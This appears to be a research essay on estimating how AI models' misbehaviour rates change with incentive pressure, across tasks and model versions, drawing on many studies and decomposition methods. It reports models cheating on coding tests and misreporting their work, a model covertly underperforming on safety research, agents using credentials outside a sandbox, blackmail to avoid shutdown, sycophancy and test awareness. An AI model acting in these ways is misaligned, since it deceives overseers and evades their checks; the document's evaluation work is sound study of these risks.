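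Confusion can't fully explain the cheating in the coding study, because the models usually recognised that they were breaking the specification. Two AI judges read the reasoning from all 467 attempts in which a model cheated, and both found that the model had recognised the conflict with the specification in 97% of them and had called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating in 34%. But a model can recognise a conflict without knowing which instruction its user would want it to follow, so confusion may still explain some of the cheating.

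The models' explanations to the user afterwards help to separate these cases. Kimi clearly explained the conflict in 70 of the 83 attempts in which it cheated, and often asked for the test to be corrected. That looks like an open, if mistaken, decision about conflicting instructions. Gemini never clearly explained the conflict, and in 64 of 120 attempts it described code that broke the specification as if the code followed it. Unclear instructions might explain why Gemini passed the faulty test, but not why it misreported what it had done. GPT-5.6 fell between the two, clearly explaining the conflict in 19 of 103 attempts.

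### What models say and what they do

GPT-5.6 and Kimi never chose a shortcut in the hypothetical dilemmas, but they cheated in 86% and 69% of the coding attempts. The two Claude models refused in both studies. Ozer and Nti compared stated and actual shortcut rates for each of the five registered models at each of three pressure levels. Across those 15 combinations, the rank correlation was 0.30, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Including Gemini and Kimi raised the number of combinations to 21 and lowered the correlation to 0.08.

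Both correlations are very imprecise. Results from the same model at three pressure levels are not independent, and most of the stated rates were zero, which leaves little variation to correlate. The dilemmas also involved different shortcuts from the coding tasks. The clearest finding is that a model could refuse to endorse shortcuts and still take them.

A broader study, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), asked twelve models to predict how often they would misbehave, or show some other behaviour, in each condition of nine evaluations. When the models saw only a description of each situation, the correlation between predicted and measured rates averaged 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated just as well with the measured rates, at 0.28, so the models seem to have drawn on general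 knowledge of AI systems rather than knowledge of themselves.

On PropensityBench, one of the nine evaluations, Blandfort and Pawar asked models about their own conduct. The models denied almost everything, and their predictions were on average 42 percentage points too low. When the models could see the exact questions, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at only 0.06, while their predictions about AI agents in general correlated at 0.43. This resembles the difference between 1 and 64 shortcuts in 700 in Ozer and Nti's dilemmas. A response curve based on what models say about themselves would probably stay close to zero at every pressure level.

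Asking models what they want is also a poor way to choose an incentive. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as policies or lives saved in different countries, and found that each ranked them consistently. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which the best entry would bring about an outcome they had ranked high or low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Simply urging the models to do well improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations.

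*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that how well a model's preferences predict its behaviour depends on the kind of behaviour. Five models ranked 72 possible recipients of donations, and the rankings almost perfectly predicted which recipients they would advise a user to support. But when correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a recipient, only two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, and one tended to do worse. On longer tasks that required the model to act, the study found no effect.

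Neither of these experiments measured misconduct, and a model might cheat for a reward even if the reward doesn't lead it to write a better essay. Still, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch for money. It used models' stated preferences to predict their choices in games, and the predictions were most consistently wrong about how much the model would earn for itself.

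Some of the evidence is positive. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five older models to rate their motivation to do various tasks from 0 to 100. The ratings were repeatable, with an average correlation of 0.88 when the models were asked twice, and they predicted which of two tasks a model would choose in a separate conversation. They also correlated at 0.33 with the quality of the work. But some of that correlation may come from differences in how feasible the tasks are. Counting to a billion gets a low rating and is also impossible to finish, so the rating could predict poor work even if it didn't reflect the model's motivation.

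The format of the question also matters. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) criticises the common practice of forcing models to choose between two answers. Ozer and Nti's dilemmas ended with such a choice too, so a model that would have asked its manager for more time had to pick the honest option or the shortcut. In the coding study, models could report the conflict instead, and the Claude models did so in 238 of 240 attempts.

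## Does the curve carry over to new tasks and later versions?

Suppose a company measures Model A's response curve on coding tasks in March. By June, the developer has replaced Model A with a new version, and the company wants to use it for expense claims. The March curve is still useful if the slope stays roughly the same across both changes, or shifts in a way the company can predict. Researchers have hardly tested this for slopes. They have tested whether other measured tendencies predict behaviour on new tasks, and have tracked a few tendencies across model versions.

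### Propensities with an ideal band

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* offers a way to measure a propensity on any set of questions, including ones where both too much and too little of it lead to failure. For example, a model has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance has the highest average payoff, $15. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, so a model picks the best option only if its caution is within a limited range. The paper puts this range between −3 and 1, on a scale where higher numbers mean more caution.

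The probability of picking the best option is the product of two logistic curves, so the paper calls the formula bilogistic:

*probability of success = A × F(a(θ − l)) × F(a(u − θ))*

*θ* is the model's propensity, *l* and *u* are the lower and upper ends of the band, and *F* is the logistic curve. *a* sets how quickly success falls off at the ends, and *A* scales the peak to 100%. For the choice above, with *a* at about 1.65, a model at −1, the middle of the band, always picks the best option. A model at 1 picks it about 54% of the time, and one at 3 picks it 4% of the time. If more of a quality never lowers success, as with most abilities, *u* is infinite and the formula becomes an ordinary logistic curve.

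The researchers estimated *θ* by giving each model about 250 easy questions with different bands and finding the value that best fit its right and wrong answers. They did this for four propensities in twelve models. Each model gets one *θ* for each propensity in a given condition, so *θ* describes a level. This curve has the model's own propensity on its horizontal axis, where a response curve has the incentive.

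The paper's closest measure to a slope is steerability, the correlation between the seven levels that the prompts asked for, from −3 to +3, and the levels the model showed. It was 0.9 or higher in most cases, but only 0.12 when the researchers tried to change how introverted Nvidia's Nemotron was. However, a correlation shows how closely the points follow a straight line, not how steep the line is. If one model moved from −0.3 to +0.3 and another from −3 to +3, both in equal steps, both would have a correlation of 1. GPT-4o's estimates for one propensity give a correlation of about 0.96, although the three middle prompts produced nearly the same behaviour.

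### Predicting answers on other benchmarks

The researchers then used 360 questions from two existing datasets. Half of the questions had no answer in the accompanying text, so a model that tends to answer without the necessary knowledge should do badly on them. The researchers prompted the models to be timid, neutral or overconfident, and trained a statistical predictor of which questions each model would get right. The predictor started with 18 ratings of the abilities each question demands. The researchers then added a rating of how much the question encourages answering without the necessary knowledge.

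The predictor's score is how often it ranked a question the model got right above one the model got wrong, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the new rating raised the average score from 0.686 to 0.703 for timid models, from 0.673 to 0.689 for neutral ones and from 0.670 to 0.689 for overconfident ones.

A harder test used six benchmarks not designed to measure propensities, including questions from law school and civil service exams. When the predictor was trained on five benchmarks and tested on the sixth, ratings for three propensities improved its score by 0.019 on average. The score rose for 10 of the 12 models (p = 0.0068). When the training data included other questions from the same benchmark, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. The propensity ratings therefore helped mainly with unfamiliar tasks, though the improvement there was small.

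This test doesn't show that a *θ* measured on the 250 easy questions predicts anything elsewhere, although the paper's abstract describes it as propensities estimated on one benchmark predicting behaviour on others. The ratings given to the predictor describe only the questions. It learned how each model reacts to such questions from that model's results on the other benchmarks.

In the test with 360 questions, the researchers also created the timid and overconfident models by prompting. Even perfect predictions would show only that a prompt has similar effects on different questions and that the ratings can capture those effects, not that models have stable slopes of their own. A more direct test would estimate *θ* for many unprompted models on the easy questions, then check whether the models with the highest *θ* answer the most unanswerable questions elsewhere.

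In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026), Romero, Li and colleagues extended the method to 28 propensities, including patience, conscientiousness and Machiavellianism. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 multiple-choice questions, each meant to separate two neighbouring levels of one propensity. GPT-5.1 then judged the band for each question without seeing the intended one. GPT-5.1's band matched the intended one exactly for 30.5% of the questions and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%. An error of one level matters because a question meant to separate level 1 from level 2 may instead separate level 2 from level 3.

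Romero and colleagues haven't yet used the battery to measure an AI system, and its questions don't vary the strength of the incentive. But they wrote questions for each propensity in ten settings, such as financial advice and cybersecurity, so someone could estimate a model's propensity in nine settings and try to predict its answers in the tenth.

### Quirks that belong to one model

Researchers need to know what kind of difference exists between models before asking whether it carries over. If Model A rates more actions as wrong than Model B, it may judge some actions differently, or it may just give higher numbers to everything, a tendency psychologists call response bias.

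Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, separated these possibilities by asking ten open models to rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, how concrete or how moral each word is. They collected 74.9 million ratings and divided the variation on each scale into four parts:

*rating = overall average + word effect + model effect + word-by-model effect + noise*

The word effect covers what the models agree on, such as "funeral" being less pleasant than "holiday". The model effect is response bias. The word-by-model effect, called idiosyncrasy, is how much higher or lower a model rates a particular word than the consensus and its own response bias would predict.

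Idiosyncrasy accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine a word seemed. In simulated data with no idiosyncrasy, the same analysis attributed less than 0.033% of the variation to it, so chance can't explain the result.

These quirks also carried over from one scale to another. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted each model's quirks on one scale from its quirks on the other 13, and also from other models' quirks. A model's own quirks explained between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much variation as other models' quirks did, depending on the model.

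This is good evidence that models differ in more than noise and response bias. Its main weakness is that each model rated each word five times with the same prompt. The noise term therefore includes variation from random sampling but not from changes in wording, and some quirks might disappear with a rephrased question. Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether the quirks predict a model's behavior outside rating tasks.

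### What the same analysis would need for slopes

The engineer could divide up response curves in the same way, by letting the slope in the regression equation vary with the scenario as well as the model:

*log-odds of misbehaviour = (a + a<sub>m</sub> + u<sub>k</sub> + u<sub>mk</sub>) + (b + b<sub>m</sub> + v<sub>k</sub> + v<sub>mk</sub>)x*

As before, the baseline in the first bracket varies with the model *m*, the scenario *k* and the combination of the two. The slope in the second bracket now varies in the same way. A model's extra sensitivity to incentives appears in *b<sub>m</sub>* if it holds across scenarios, and in *v<sub>mk</sub>* if it is limited to expense claims.

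A slope is likely to carry over to new tasks if *b<sub>m</sub>* varies a lot compared with *v<sub>mk</sub>*. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.15 for *b<sub>m</sub>* and 0.30 for *v<sub>mk</sub>*. Ignoring sampling error, lasting differences between models then account for only 20% of the variation in slopes from these two terms in a single scenario. Averaging each model's slope over ten scenarios raises the share to 71%, and averaging over 40 raises it to 91%.

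For this analysis, every model must face every scenario at every pressure level, with several wordings and repeated runs. Ten models, 40 scenarios, six levels, five wordings and ten repeats would make 120,000 runs, less than a fifth of the number in *Propensity Inference*. Writing 40 unrelated scenarios would be harder, since the 11 settings in that study were variations on only six.

The engineer could also copy the test of whether quirks carry over. If they do, a model's unusual sensitivity to fines should be easier to predict from its own sensitivity to deadlines and threats than from other models' sensitivity to fines. The results from the points game are discouraging, because the models' ranking for giving up points to avoid deletion was the reverse of their ranking for giving up points to avoid losing computing power.

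Response bias could affect slopes too, if a model changes its behaviour whenever someone adds a message, so the engineer also needs a neutral message for comparison.

### Sycophancy from pretraining to release

Huang and Cai (2026) included such a message in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, a study of 741 checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved during training) from 30 series of open models. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give in to a user who offers an opinion or objects but gives no new evidence.

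In one trial, a narrator admits to putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Huang and Cai write the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so every checkpoint starts from the same answer. The user then replies with one of 13 lines that apply pressure, such as a confident opinion, "Are you sure?" or an insult, or with a neutral remark about having looked at the question again. Huang and Cai measure how much more often the model changes its verdict after pressure than after the neutral remark.

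The comparison matters because models also change their verdicts without pressure. One early checkpoint of OLMo-3 7B, a small open model, changed its verdict about 46% of the time after the neutral remark.

How much one confidently stated opinion changed a model's verdict varied from question to question. The model's unpressured answers explained a median of 71% of that variation for moral questions and 45% for factual claims. The rest depended on how the model responded to pressure itself. Huang and Cai used a late checkpoint of OLMo-3 7B to predict how the released versions would respond to all 13 lines. Adding the checkpoint's responses to pressure removed more than 90% of the error that remained after using its unpressured answers.

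The average tendency to yield emerged at different stages of training in different models. In OLMo-3 7B, it rose sharply towards the end of pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. An opposing opinion raised the rate of changed verdicts by 24 percentage points before developers added examples of instructions to the training data, and by 59 points 2,000 training steps later. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first available checkpoint. In Apertus 8B, the effect stayed fairly low until supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers, and then rose from 10 to 27 points.

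Across 29 series of models, post-training raised the average in some and lowered it in others, by a median of 11 points. Most of these models already yielded before post-training, so developers' rewarding of agreeable answers does not fully explain their sycophancy.

The questions on which a model yielded most were much less stable. In most series, the checkpoint at the end of pretraining helped predict them barely better than unpressured answers alone. The pattern formed mainly during supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. For Tülu-3 8B, using the checkpoint after preference optimisation removed 85% of the remaining prediction error. Using a sibling model with the same pretrained weights but different later training removed only 19%.

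Two models built on Llama 3.1 8B differed widely in the peanut trial. An opposing opinion raised the rate of changed verdicts from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own version. Similarly, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* found a correlation of 0.92 between prompts to be cautious or reckless and measured risk aversion in one version of Qwen 3 4B, but only 0.41 in its reasoning version.

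In the slope equation, the average amount of yielding corresponds roughly to *b<sub>m</sub>* and the pattern across questions to *v<sub>mk</sub>*. The 13 lines have no measured strength, so the study measures how much yielding changes between no pressure and some pressure, but not a slope across several levels. Its questions also ask for verdicts on other people's actions, whereas the engineer wants to know whether a model will break a rule itself.

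The result still matters for a company that has tested an older version and wants to know where the new one will fail. Huang and Cai identified the 20% of questions on which Tülu-3 70B yielded most. Predicting those questions from the model's preceding checkpoint was 90% correct, and predicting them from a sibling model with the same pretrained weights was 50% correct, compared with 20% for guessing. An old test is therefore more useful if the developer continued training from the tested version than if it started again from the pretrained weights.

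There are exceptions. OLMo-2 32B formed most of its pattern in reinforcement learning, the last stage of its training, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results. In five versions of OLMo-3 7B that had only reinforcement learning after pretraining, the pretrained weights removed between 33% and 94% of the remaining error. The study can't show which part of training causes such differences, because the data, method and length of training all change together.

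### Weights, prompts and agents

So far, we have treated the weights as the equivalent of the genotype. But a company uses weights together with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation), tools and safety filters, any of which could change the curve.

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, measured how much the preferences of open models depend on the prompt. In one game, a player offers someone a share of a pot of money and keeps the whole pot if the other person rejects the offer, so a player who cared only about money would offer nothing. Most models offered close to half, and the size of the pot made almost no difference to the share, so their response curves for the amount of money at stake were nearly flat.

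Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving away about 1% when it advised the player who divided the pot, but gave away about 44% when it played that role itself. When Cook and colleagues rewrote the game as a currency trade with the same payoffs, several models shifted towards keeping everything. Many people would also share a gift more readily than the profit from a trade, so this shift doesn't necessarily mean that the models' preferences are unstable.

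Personas mattered mainly for Gemma 3. Without a persona, it kept the whole pot. The choice among 60 fictional personas explained about two-thirds of the variation in its offers, compared with 6% or less in the other models. But in a second task, personas had almost no effect on Gemma 3 either, so a model whose behavior is easy to change with a prompt in one task may be hard to change in another.

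That second task measured patience. A worker can accept a job at the wage on offer or wait for a better one, and the model's choices show how much it values next period's income compared with this period's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Phi 4 scored roughly 0.58 when the same problem was framed as selling a financial asset and 0.20 when it was framed as finding a job. Mistral Small 3.1 scored about 0.18 on the asset version and 0.64 on the job version, so which model was more patient depended on the framing.

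These results show that the prompt can change the level of a preference, and can even reverse the order of two models, but they leave open whether it changes the slope. In PropensityBench, renaming the forbidden tool greatly changed how often models used it before any pressure, but barely changed the ranking of models by how much they shifted under pressure. A system prompt might likewise raise or lower the whole curve without changing its slope. The engineer could test this by measuring the curve under several system prompts.

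An agent's own history can also change its behaviour. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a trait as stationary if it stays the same throughout a conversation, and reflective if it mirrors the model's earlier behaviour in that conversation. To tell the two apart, Ward and colleagues filled the start of a conversation with answers they had chosen, then measured the answers that followed.

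GPT-4's harmfulness was roughly stationary, meaning it hardly depended on whether the earlier answers were harmful. Its truthfulness was reflective after a long series of false answers, which made further false answers more likely. The older models tested didn't show this effect, perhaps because they were less able to pick up the pattern. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the distinction matters more for agents that work for hours and can see their own past actions. If honesty is reflective in such an agent, one dishonest shortcut makes another more likely, and a curve measured in fresh conversations will be too low.

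Safety filters can change which model responds. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable has stricter filters. When Fable's filters block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. If a tester gave Fable requests that became more dangerous at each pressure level, the lower part of the curve would describe Fable and the upper part Opus 4.8.

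Anyone who publishes a curve should describe the whole system that produced it, including the system prompt, tools and filters. Results from Hardy and colleagues support this, since the researchers could rank fixed combinations of model and scaffold much more reliably than the models alone.

### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did less work on coding tasks when they looked like safety research. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, OpenAI tested this with pairs of tasks whose code did the same thing. OpenAI changed the names, comments and documentation so that one task in each pair appeared to be about AI safety and the other about making AI more capable.

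thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes the main result. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. When OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, Astra's gap grew by half, to about nine percentage points.

The gap grew from close to zero to six points during Astra's reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports that one of the automatic graders used in that training sometimes gave a higher score to quietly doing less than to refusing or doing the whole task. OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader caused the gap. Removing the effect of one fine-tuning dataset from the final weights made the gap disappear, but further experiments didn't show that the dataset alone was responsible.

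Ethical doubts seem to be part of the explanation. The gap fell only to 5 points when open refusals were left out, but to 0.75 points when every run in which Astra expressed even a brief ethical doubt in its reasoning was left out. This doesn't prove that the doubts caused the poor work. The runs with doubts may have been the ones where the safety theme was most obvious, and the theme could have affected the work in some other way.

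The six-point gap (about 0.54 in log-odds) is more than a level, because it compares the same model in two conditions. But it isn't a slope, because "safety" and "capabilities" are labels with no order from weak to strong, and OpenAI didn't vary what the model would gain by doing less. It does show that a new version can respond strongly to a condition that hardly affected the old one. Sol's response to the safety label would not have predicted Astra's.

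### Sandbox escapes in five Claude models

Anthropic's figures for sandbox misuse give each model's overall rate, not how that rate changes with incentives. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and that most of the tasks were impossible to finish without escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

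The fall from 39% to 3.1% is very large, about 3.0 in log-odds. But because honest work would usually fail, the scenarios describe something like one high level of pressure, so two very different changes to the curve could produce the same fall. The curves in the table are invented, and the sandbox test is at level 6.

| Pressure level | 0 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3% | 39% | 83% |
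| New version with a lower baseline and the same slope | 0.2% | 3% | 19% |
| New version with the same baseline and no slope | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Both new versions would pass the sandbox test equally well. Under stronger pressure, the one that kept its slope would misbehave about six times as often as the other. Anthropic could distinguish the two cases by running the same scenarios with a working honest route and with higher stakes.

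Part of the fall may also come from evaluation awareness. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

A new version can also improve on one test and get worse on another. Mythos 5.1 misused the sandbox about half as often as Mythos 5 and almost never attempted to deliver malicious code in AISI's scenarios. Yet Anthropic describes it as "less honest under pressure" than recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions in system prompts to state things it knew to be false. This description doesn't give a slope, because Mythos 5.1 could be less honest at every level of pressure or only when the pressure is high.

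Outside testers may also receive a version that the developer never releases. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes that METR, which evaluates advanced AI, tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. Huang and Cai found that some open models formed much of their pattern of yielding in the last stage of training, so a curve measured before that stage could be wrong about the released model. The safest check is to run both versions on the same scenarios at several pressure levels and compare the slopes of their curves.

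## Is a curve worth estimating instead of a single rate?

Testing two versions of a model at several pressure levels takes more work than measuring one rate for each, but a single rate can lead a firm to choose the wrong model. Suppose a firm is choosing between Models A and B from the worked example, whose curves cross at about level 4. A test suite with equal numbers of runs at levels 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 would give overall cheating rates of about 30% for Model A and 17% for Model B. If the firm picks Model B on this evidence and uses it for low-pressure work at level 2, Model B will cheat in 10.5% of runs, whereas Model A would have cheated in 5.3%.

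A suite of calm tasks misleads in the other direction. At level 0, the cheating rates are 2% for Model A and 8% for Model B, so Model A looks safer. A firm whose tasks are at level 8 and that therefore picks Model A will see cheating in 53% of runs, instead of 22% with Model B.

Each suite gives an accurate rate for its own mix of situations. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* criticizes summary scores for propensities in general because they change with the mix. A firm needs the rate at its own incentives, which the designers of a public test can't know in advance, but it can look up that rate on a curve. The problem also affects real models, since GPT-4o overtook o3-mini in PropensityBench as the pressure rose.

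A curve also helps a firm decide whether to change the model or the working conditions. Easing the pressure from level 8 to level 6 would cut Model A's cheating from 53% to 29%, but Model B's only from 22% to 18%. A firm that uses Model A therefore has much more to gain from loosening deadlines.

### Dividing the blame

Suppose the firm has been using Model B at pressure level 2. In the same month, it switches to Model A and tightens its deadlines, which raises the pressure to level 8. The cheating rate rises by 42.2 percentage points, from 10.5% to 52.7%. The head of engineering blames the new model, and the company that sells it blames the deadlines. The table gives the rates for all four combinations of model and pressure level.

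| | Level 2 | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Model B | 10.5% | 22.4% |
| Model A | 5.3% | 52.7% |

One way to divide the rise is to imagine the changes happening one at a time. If the deadlines tighten first, Model B's rate goes from 10.5% to 22.4%, so the deadlines account for 11.9 points and the switch to Model A for the other 30.3. If the model changes first, the rate falls from 10.5% to 5.3%, so the switch accounts for −5.2 points and the deadlines for 47.4. Depending on the order, the switch either accounts for most of the rise or slightly reduces it.

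Economists meet this problem when they divide a change in wages or inequality among several causes. Biewen (2012), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, proves that the shares are the same in every order only if all the interactions are zero. The alternative is to report the interaction as a separate item:

*42.2 = 11.9 (tighter deadlines alone) − 5.2 (new model alone) + 35.5 (both together)*

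The 35.5 points are the difference between Model A's reaction to the deadlines (47.4) and Model B's (11.9). They arise only when the firm makes both changes, so assigning them to either change is arbitrary, as in Lewontin's example of two men building a wall. The same problem can arise with real data. In Biewen's analysis of rising income inequality in Germany between 1999/2000 and 2005/2006, changes to the tax system account for 13% to 28% of the rise, depending on the order in which the factors are considered.

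Biewen's formula avoids choosing an order for the changes but still requires choosing a starting point. If the firm starts from the present, restoring the old deadlines alone would lower cheating by 47.4 points, and restoring the old model alone would lower it by 30.3. Both figures differ from those in the formula, although the interaction is still 35.5. Switching to log-odds doesn't remove the dependence on the starting point, because the two models' slopes differ on that scale too.

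Another approach averages over the orders. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for economic models. The method comes from a game theory rule for dividing a joint gain among players. It is the only rule with these four properties: the shares add up to the total, the order doesn't matter, a cause that never changes the outcome gets nothing, and when outcomes are added together, each cause's shares add up too. With two causes, each gets its separate effect plus half of the interaction, which gives 29.7 points to the deadlines and 12.5 to the model.

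Averaging stops either side from choosing the order that suits it. But the 12.5 points attributed to the model don't match the result of any experiment, because switching from Model B to Model A changes the rate by −5.2 points at level 2 and by +30.3 at level 8. The shares also depend on the scale. The deadlines' share is 70% when measured in percentage points and 87% in log-odds. Audoly and colleagues warn that shares can mislead when some are negative. If the pressure rises only to level 5, for example, the deadlines' share is about 105% and the model's is −5%.

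The firm can learn more by running Model B at level 8 and Model A at level 2, the two combinations it has never used. With 200 runs of each of the four combinations on the same tasks, the standard error of the interaction would be about 5 points, which is small compared with 35.5. The firm has to do this while it still has access to Model B. If it had also changed the system prompt, it would have eight combinations to test and six possible orders for the three changes.

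Once the firm has the four rates, it can compare its options directly without working out how much each change contributed to the cheating. Bringing back Model B and keeping the tight deadlines would lower cheating to 22.4%. Reversing both changes would lower it to 10.5%. Keeping Model A and relaxing the deadlines would lower it to 5.3%, the best of the three results. If the firm had already had both models' curves, and its own work resembled the test scenarios, it could have predicted these rates before making either change.

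### The case for something simpler

Some safety decisions need only a worst-case rate. If a model sabotages a chemical plant in 1% of runs under the hardest conditions anyone can devise, the operator should keep it away from the plant, however the rate changes across milder conditions. If the worst-case rate is acceptable, the milder rates are too. This is a good reason to test at the top of the scale first. But the top of the scale may not be the worst case. Gemini 3 Flash broke the purchasing rule most often under the smallest fine, and a model may also behave better at the top because the scenario looks like a test. A few checks at lower levels would guard against this without requiring a full curve.

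Estimating a curve also takes more runs than estimating a single rate. Twenty scenarios with ten repeats each take 200 runs at one pressure level and 1,200 at six. Using five wordings at each level raises the total to 6,000.

Estimating a curve takes fewer extra runs if it is straight in log-odds, because the data from each level then help to estimate the rates at the others. Suppose the engineer can do 600 runs of Model B in one scenario. If all of them are at level 8, the standard error of the rate at that level is 1.7 percentage points. Spreading them evenly over six levels and fitting a line raises that error to 2.2 points, but also gives an estimate for level 2 with a standard error of 1.7 points. A firm that knows its pressure level and doesn't expect it to change should therefore put all its runs at that level, while someone testing a model for many firms should spread them out.

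When a behaviour is rare, estimating a slope may take too many runs to be practical. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of runs at no pressure and 0.5% at high pressure, a fivefold increase. With 1,000 runs at each level, the engineer would expect one case at no pressure and five at high pressure. The estimated rise of 1.6 in log-odds would have a standard error of about 1.1, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Reducing that error to 0.4 would take about 7,500 runs at each level, and the most dangerous behaviour may be far rarer.

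Järviniemi and colleagues suggest studying more ambiguous or lower-stakes behaviour, which happens more often. That would make slopes measurable, but someone would still have to show that a model's slope for minor corner-cutting predicts its slope for serious sabotage. Until then, it is better to report a simple upper limit on the rate of sabotage.

The developer may also replace the model before anyone uses the estimate. If a study takes two months and the model is in service for four, the curve describes the current model for only two months. A rough rate for the current model may then be more useful than a careful curve for the previous one. Much of the delay comes from writing scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues found it hard to design settings in which all 12 of their factors made sense, and they give this as the main reason they didn't have more settings. Once the scenarios exist,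 the engineer can run each new version through them quickly.

Reusing scenarios is risky because a developer can train a model on a published scale. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) describes a test in which some models had blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Training on very similar prompts substantially reduced the blackmail rate but did not improve the model's results on a separate alignment assessment. Similar training on a pressure scale could flatten the curve for the published prompts while leaving the model just as sensitive to other incentives.

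A single published rate has the same weakness, but a scale takes more work to replace. The remedy is to keep some scenarios private. If a model's slope is near zero on the public scenarios and steep on the private ones, the developer has probably trained against the test, intentionally or not.

### The situationist objection

The extra work of estimating a curve is pointless if incentive-sensitivity isn't a lasting property of a model. Psychologists long argued over the same question about people. In 1929, Theodore Newcomb published a study of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp. To test whether a boy who was outgoing in one situation was outgoing in others, he kept daily records of behavior such as how much each boy talked at meals. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) reports that the average correlation between situations was only about 0.14.

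Walter Mischel had reviewed decades of such results in his book *Personality and Assessment* (1968). Researchers had assumed that a conscientious person would be more conscientious than others in nearly every situation, but the data didn't support this. The view that behaviour depends mainly on the situation became known as situationism. A situationist about AI would expect that a model could be very sensitive to deadlines when coding but unremarkable when handling expense claims. The points game fits that view, since changing the threat reversed the models' ranking.

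Psychologists most often responded by averaging behaviour over many situations. If behaviour in any two situations correlates at 0.14, a boy's average over 21 of them should correlate at about 0.77 with his average over 21 others. The average therefore reflects a stable difference between people, but it should correlate at only about 0.33 with his behaviour in any one new situation. Similarly, a model's misbehaviour rate on a large benchmark might barely change when someone repeats the test with new scenarios, and still poorly predict what the model does at one firm.

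Many psychologists read Mischel's 1968 book as an attack on the idea of personality. Mischel said his point was that they had been looking for consistency in the wrong place. Two people may be equally aggressive on average, but one bullies subordinates and is friendly to superiors, while the other does the reverse. If each person's pattern stays the same over time, the pattern is itself a lasting feature of that person.

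In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) tested this idea at another summer camp, for children aged 7 to 13. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. They recorded how each child behaved in five situations: when another child teased or provoked them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them.

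The researchers compared each child with the average child in the same situation, which removed the effect of some situations provoking everyone. One child was unusually aggressive when an adult gave a warning, and another was when another child was friendly. The researchers then split the observations into two sets and checked whether each child's pattern was the same in both. The average correlation between the two sets was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly, helpful talk. If the variation had been pure noise, these averages should have been near zero.

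The correlations are modest, and the one for helpful talk is weak. They are still good evidence for Mischel and Shoda's conclusion that an "if… then…" pattern can be a trait, because a correlation within one child depends on the shape of the pattern, not on the child's overall level of aggression. A response curve is also an "if… then…" pattern. For example, if the pressure is at level 8, then Model A cheats in about half of its runs.

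### When the reply is empty

An AI model can show this kind of stability trivially, because its weights don't change between runs. If the engineer repeats the same 100 prompts next week, the cheating rates will be nearly the same. Any model would look stable by that standard, even one whose rate jumped unpredictably whenever someone changed a word. The children's second set of observations came from new encounters, so the equivalent test for a model would use new wordings and scenarios.

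If a model has a separate pattern for every wording, the reply to the situationist has no content. The engineer could always describe the results as "if the prompt is this one, then the rate is that one", but that would only list the results and wouldn't predict the rate for any other prompt.

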